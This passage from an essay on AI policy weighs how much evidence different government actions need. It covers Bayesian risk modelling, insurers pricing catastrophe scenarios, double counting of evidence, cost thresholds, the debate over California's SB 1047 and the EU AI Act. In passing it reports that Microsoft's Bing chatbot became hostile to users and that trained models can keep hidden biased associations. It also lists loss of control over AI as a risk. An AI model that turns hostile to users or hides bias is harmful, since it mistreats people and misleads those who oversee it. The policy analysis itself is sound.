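Multiplying the probabilities of individual steps can also give the wrong result if the steps depend on one another. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that published attempts to quantify AI risk often overlook this dependence. Suppose falling incomes and an unresponsive government each have a 50 per cent chance. If they are independent, the chance of both is 25 per cent. If an unresponsive government has an 80 per cent chance when incomes fall and a 20 per cent chance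 when they don't, its overall chance is still 50 per cent, but the chance of both is 40 per cent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* recommends considering Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that show how the probability of each event depends on other events. These networks make the links explicit, but experts then have to estimate many more probabilities, often with little evidence.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) addresses dangers that nobody has thought of yet, which no calculation can include. It proposes that one team write detailed scenarios of catastrophes and that insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, then estimate how likely each is and what it would cost. Officials would combine the results, and the teams would repeat the process as new scenarios emerged. US terrorism insurance provides a precedent. In 2024 the government asked insurers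 to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the quantity of explosive and the wind.

The two teams should work independently, so that the people who invented a story don't also decide how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues also want scenarios with many causes and possible countermeasures, which give underwriters more to examine. They argue the process can reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency, because a vague danger may look much less likely once someone has to write out every step.

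For the claim about economic influence, this could work for sudden events along the way. A team might describe a year in which income tax revenue falls by a quarter and the government replaces it with a levy on three AI companies. Underwriters could estimate the chance of that and the cost to the public budget. They would struggle if the same change took twenty years and no single year looked like a catastrophe. Carpenter and colleagues start from a basic model in which losses are separate events that arrive at a constant average rate, whereas in gradual disempowerment each loss of influence makes the next one easier.

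### Counting each piece of evidence once

All these methods go wrong if an analyst counts the same evidence twice, which is easy to do when a debate relies on a few datasets. The versions of the payroll study, the Stanford dashboard and Tawil's summary of the decline among young workers all draw on ADP records. They are one body of evidence with several updates, but someone who counts publications would find four or five confirmations.

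The error can be large. Suppose the analyst with the three scenarios sees the Bureau of Labor Statistics report a sharp fall in the labour share, then sees the same fall in another series calculated from the same national accounts. Treating the second report as independent would raise the probability of the extreme scenario from 61 to 87 per cent, although the analyst has learned almost nothing new.

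Double counting takes a different form in each method. In evidential pluralism, the evidence for the mechanism may come from the same data as the correlation. For example, the finding that young people's employment fell most where AI does tasks by itself uses the same payroll records as the main result, so any fault in those records affects both. In GRADE-CERQual, two papers from one period of fieldwork can look like two studies. This might happen with the report by Elish and Watkins and the Sepsis Watch developers' own paper. Underwriters may have two scenarios that begin with the same collapse in tax revenue. If that collapse has a 3 per cent chance and leads to a crisis in both scenarios, the chance of a crisis by this route is at most 3 per cent, and adding the scenarios' probabilities would wrongly make it 6 per cent.

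A practical safeguard is to list each underlying dataset, interview and experiment once, instead of listing the publications. Where two entries share a source, the analyst should ask how probable the second result was under each scenario, given the first. If it was almost certain under all of them, it should hardly change the conclusion.

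## Deciding how much evidence an action needs

In the worked example above, the chance that people will lose much of their influence over the state because of AI is 11 per cent. Whether that is high enough for a government to act depends on the action. Many people would carry an umbrella if the chance of rain were 11 per cent, but few would cancel a wedding. Arguments about whether there is "enough evidence" of harm from AI often stay unresolved because nobody has said which action the evidence is supposed to justify.

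### The action threshold

Let p be the probability of the harm, L the loss if it happens, s the share of that loss a measure would prevent, and C the cost of the measure. The expected benefit of the measure is p × s × L, so it is worth adopting if p × s × L exceeds C, or equivalently if p is greater than C / (s × L).

Suppose the loss would be $200 billion and a measure would prevent a quarter of it. If the measure costs $1 billion, the threshold probability of the loss is 1 / (0.25 × 200), or 2 per cent. Equally effective measures costing $100 million and $10 billion have thresholds of 0.2 per cent and 20 per cent. An analyst who puts the probability at 11 per cent should support the first two measures and oppose the third, on the same evidence. The cost has to include the benefits people give up, such as the help a delayed hospital tool would have given patients.

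The threshold also depends on the share of the loss that a measure would prevent, which gets too little attention. If the $1 billion measure would prevent 1 per cent of the loss instead of a quarter, the threshold rises from 2 to 50 per cent. Evidence that AI is harming people does not show that a particular rule would help them. A country that limits automation may lose the work to competitors abroad, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that a remedy in one system can shift the burden to another.

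Direct evidence about the share of loss a measure would prevent is scarce. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey in which 76 experts rated 27 measures. Depending on the risk, between 70 and 91 per cent of the experts agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective, and between 62 and 87 per cent agreed that outside audits before a model's release would be. These percentages measure agreement among experts, so a measure that nearly all of them consider effective might still prevent only a fiftieth of the loss.

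### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

The formula assumes that a government must act now or never, but a government can often wait and learn more. Suppose a measure costs $4 billion, would prevent a quarter of the $200 billion loss, and the probability of the harm is 10 per cent. The threshold is 8 per cent, so the measure is worth taking, with an expected net benefit of $1 billion (0.10 × 50 − 4). Suppose also that a study will show within a year whether the harm is coming. A government that waits for the result pays for the measure only if the harm is coming. If the measure would work as well a year later, waiting has an expected net benefit of $4.6 billion (0.10 × (50 − 4)). That is $3.6 billion more than acting now, so the government should pay at most $3.6 billion for the study.

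The answer changes if delay makes the harm harder to undo. If a year's delay means the measure would prevent only 5 per cent of the loss, waiting is worth $0.6 billion (0.10 × (10 − 4)), and the government should act at once. Waiting and acting at once are equally good if the measure would still prevent 7 per cent after the delay.

Measures can be hard to reverse too. Suppose the government spreads the $4 billion evenly over four years and can repeal the measure after the first, when the study's results arrive. It then spends the full amount if the harm is coming and $1 billion if it isn't. The expected cost falls to $1.3 billion and the net benefit rises to $3.7 billion. This approach is somewhat worse than waiting if delay is harmless, but much better if delay does damage. Expiry dates therefore make it easier to justify acting on weak evidence, although people who profit from a rule may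 fight to keep it.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the same problem for land in 1974. People who leave a wild valley alone can still build on it later, but they can't restore it after building, so waiting has extra value if they expect to learn more. Both sides of the AI debate can use this argument, since people may be unable to rebuild institutions that AI damages or bring back industries that regulation drives away.

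Waiting also has little value if no useful evidence will arrive. In the earlier example, a slow fall in the labour share took eleven yearly figures to detect, so a government would learn very little from one more year of data.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Measures taken early may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or make the harm impossible to prevent. The California report adds that early choices tend to last, as the internet's initial technical design did even after its risks became apparent. The dilemma largely disappears for cheap or temporary measures, because a mistake does little damage, but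 it remains for expensive measures that would be hard to repeal.

### When people dispute the size of the loss

So far we have treated the loss as a known $200 billion, but political influence has no agreed dollar value. If people stay rich while machines and their owners make the decisions, someone who cares mainly about prosperity may see little loss, while someone who values self-government may see a catastrophe.

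It helps to calculate the threshold for each view. For a measure that would prevent a quarter of the loss, the results are:

| Size of the loss | Threshold if the measure costs $100 million | Threshold if it costs $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 2% | 20% |
| $200 billion | 0.2% | 2% |
| $2,000 billion | 0.02% | 0.2% |

At a probability of 11 per cent, all three views justify the cheaper measure, so their supporters can adopt it without agreeing on how much influence is worth. They disagree about the more expensive measure only if one of them estimates the loss at less than about $36 billion (1 / (0.11 × 0.25)). Judging whether the loss is above or below that is much easier than estimating its exact size.

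Expected-cost calculations work badly when the loss is enormous and its probability is tiny. A loss of $1,000 trillion with a one-in-a-million chance has an expected cost of $1 billion, but if the true chance is one in a billion, the expected cost is $1 million. People disagree about whether anyone can estimate such probabilities, so the result mostly reflects the guessed probability.

Adding up dollars can also hide who bears the losses. Robodebt would have been unacceptable even if its savings had exceeded its harm, because the state had no legal right to the money. Evidence that an institution is violating people's legal rights should normally be enough to justify a measure that protects those rights, even if the measure's estimated costs exceed its benefits.

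### The case for a high standard

In September 2024, during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI, 17 scholars published a short statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They argued that "highly committal" policy should rest on evidence that meets a high standard, and warned that significant legislation could do more harm than good if lawmakers did not clearly understand the risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that month and said regulation had to be based on empirical evidence.

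Their main test is marginal risk, the additional risk from AI compared with existing technologies such as search engines. If a chatbot gives dangerous instructions that anyone can find in a library, restricting the chatbot prevents little harm. For system-level harm, marginal risk is the difference between what happens with AI and what would happen without it. If officials wrongly refuse 3 per cent of benefit claims without AI and 5 per cent with it, AI accounts for only 2 of the 5 percentage points.

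The marginal-risk test can mislead when the baseline moves. If each of ten successive AI systems takes over 2 per cent of the work people still do, each adds little to the one before, but together they take over about 18 per cent of the original work (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Anyone who uses marginal risk to judge a gradual harm should therefore compare every system with the same starting point.

### The case against it

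Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is a biased sample of the harms because researchers study what is easy to measure. For example, they can easily train a language model not to insult a group of people, but it may still associate that group with worse jobs or traits, which is harder to detect. The evidence also leaves out harms that have not happened before. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded in 1986, and engineers discounted safety warnings because of those successes.

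Harms to people outside the research community are also easy to miss. Most work on fairness reflects Western concerns about race and gender, so researchers may overlook discrimination by caste or religion in India. Companies also disclose selectively. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had become hostile to users.

Casper and colleagues also compare recent statements about AI with older ones about tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming too uncertain to justify drastic action. S. J. Green, who had led research at British American Tobacco, later described the demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

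These cases show that an industry can exploit a high standard of evidence. They are weaker support for a low standard, because Casper and colleagues chose harms that turned out to be real, and such a sample can't show how often early warnings are wrong. Companies in both industries also concealed or distorted what they knew, so the most direct lesson is to make companies disclose their evidence. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues use the same two industries in their report to argue for disclosure, but add that AI companies don't necessarily have the same motives as companies in those industries.

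Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 scholars had ties to technology companies that their statement didn't list. This is a fair criticism of the disclosure and a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

### Rules that produce evidence

The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that limited understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, since these supply the missing evidence.

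They list 15 goals, including registers of advanced models, risk assessments by outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Many of these also appear in the 2024 statement by Bommasani and other scholars, though it is vaguer about what regulators should require. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, an interview about a later paper, Bommasani says that policy can speed up the production of evidence so that a lack of it doesn't stop lawmakers from acting.

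One reason to make documentation compulsory is that companies may otherwise avoid it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice against written records of product dangers, which an opposing lawyer could use in court. A company that follows such advice can truthfully report that it has no evidence of harm.

The 2024 statement also proposes a blueprint that matches possible future conditions to policy responses. For example, a parliament could decide now that it will tax AI profits to fund income support if the labour share falls below a certain level by 2029. People who disagree about whether that will happen could still agree on the response. But they would have to trust a future parliament to carry it out, and companies hurt by the tax would have years to lobby against it.

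### The cost of acting on weak evidence

A low standard of evidence can lead to many small mistakes that add up. Suppose a government adopts 20 measures against 20 harms, each of which has a 1 per cent chance of occurring and would cause a loss of $200 billion. Each measure costs $1 billion and would prevent a quarter of the loss from one harm. Together, the measures cost $20 billion and have an expected benefit of $10 billion, although each may sound like a sensible precaution. Requiring a plausible mechanism isn't enough to avoid such mistakes, as the trial of heart-attack drugs showed.

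Casper and colleagues answer that the main danger of process rules is some unnecessary paperwork, which they call practically negligible. They also note that large developers have already promised to do much of what the rules would require. They respond to the worry that disclosure will lead to stricter regulation by arguing that this would happen only if lawmakers found the information persuasive.

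The second answer is convincing, but the first overlooks two problems. Paperwork that costs a large developer little may be a serious burden for a small one. Reports that nobody reads could also give the public false confidence, so a process rule could do harm even if it cost nothing. Before requiring reports, a regulator should be able to name a decision that the information might change.

### Proof of present and future harm

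People have opposed AI rules by citing a lack of evidence for very different harms. In their 2024 letter opposing SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford centre on technology and geopolitics, made almost the same argument against rules on discrimination, saying there "really hasn't been massive evidence" of it.

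Nobody can observe a future catastrophe, but researchers have been documenting biased AI systems for years. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues cite the international scientists' judgement that evidence of harm from bias, scams and privacy violations is clear and established. The evidence for large labour-market effects and loss of control over AI is partial but growing. Someone who asks for more proof of discrimination should therefore explain what is wrong with the existing studies.

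Sociotechnical researchers and structural risk researchers both do better when they name the action they want and defend the standard of evidence it requires. Sociotechnical researchers who dismiss a scenario because it contains no observed harm should expect opponents to dismiss their own fieldwork as anecdotes. Structural risk researchers who dismiss requests for data have the opposite problem, because the same disregard for evidence would protect a company that denies harm.

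The California report counts models, simulations and comparisons with past cases as evidence, along with observed harm. Its example is that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. That prediction relies on well-tested physics. No theory of how states treat people they don't need is nearly as reliable, so a prediction about gradual disempowerment deserves less confidence, though it still counts as evidence.

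### What the EU requires of AI developers

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Most of the relevant companies have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to do this. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on these risks, signatories commit to:

- write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify;
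- model each risk with methods that are at least "state of the art";
- estimate its probability and severity, in numbers or in words such as "moderate";
- monitor the model after release and give independent evaluators free access to it;
- proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, with a safety margin.

The last commitment reverses the usual burden of proof. A regulator who wants to restrict a product normally has to show that it is dangerous, but here the companies have to justify going ahead. The code also recognises the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess. However, each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Adhering to the code is also not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

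Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information and access to models, order a model's withdrawal and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, though it describes talks with companies as its first tool. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August. By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Uuk also summarises an open letter complaining that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and urging the EU to build the capacity to check them.

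Even honest declarations may be hard to use. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that experts disagree on what the "state of the art" is. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies' evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Incident reporting may also have gaps. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that companies had to report one major incident this year, involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, but may not have to report future ones.

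Gradual system-level harms fit these rules badly. In the AI Act, "systemic risk" refers to risks specific to the most capable models. The examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. This definition could easily exclude a fall in the labour share caused by millions of firms using ordinary models. California's SB 53 also excludes a slow loss of influence, because it defines catastrophic risk by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

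Another part of the AI Act comes closer to sociotechnical research. From 2 December 2027, certain organisations that use high-risk AI systems must assess how the systems could affect people's fundamental rights before deploying them, send the results to a regulator and update the assessment if relevant circumstances change.

### Researchers' access to platform data

The EU's Digital Services Act lets outsiders study effects that companies may not report. Since 29 October 2025, vetted researchers have been able to apply for internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their research must concern systemic risks, which under the law include harm to elections, public debate and health. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and explain why they need the data. They don't have to show that the platform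 has caused harm, which is sensible because they need the data to find out whether it has.

A national regulator decides on each application, and a platform can ask for changes if the request would expose trade secrets or weaken security. A separate rule covers data that is already public. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

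This kind of access could help answer questions like the one about YouTube and radicalisation, which outsiders had to study by building test accounts and recruiting volunteers. It is less useful for studying chatbots, because the law covers a chatbot only if it belongs to a designated platform or search engine. The law doesn't cover employers' payroll records. Evaluators who gain access under the AI Act's code can test a model's abilities, but the code doesn't guarantee them records of how people use it.

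### Matching evidence to action

The table below applies the threshold to four kinds of action, again for a loss of $200 billion. The costs and the share of the loss each action would prevent are invented, and anyone with better figures can replace them. Monitoring, disclosure and access have small shares because they prevent harm only if somebody acts on what they reveal.

At a probability of 11 per cent, the first three actions meet their thresholds but restriction does not. If the labour share fell sharply and the probability rose to 22 per cent, restriction would narrowly meet its threshold too, but only if it prevented a quarter of the loss. If it prevented a fifth, its threshold would be 25 per cent and it would still fall short.

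| Action | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Probability needed | Sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, such as tracking pay at firms that adopt AI | $10 million | 2% | 0.25% | A mechanism written out step by step, in a model or scenario, and an indicator that should move if it is real |
| Disclosure, such as compulsory reports on use and incidents | $100 million | 5% | 1% | Field evidence that one link operates somewhere, or good reason to think companies hold data that would settle it |
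| Access for outside researchers | $200 million | 5% | 2% | A specific question that public data cannot answer, and a safe way to handle private data |
| Restriction, such as limits on automated decisions in government | $10 billion | 25% | 20% | Independent evidence for the main links, a comparison with similar places that don't use AI, and a trial or precedent showing that the restriction works |
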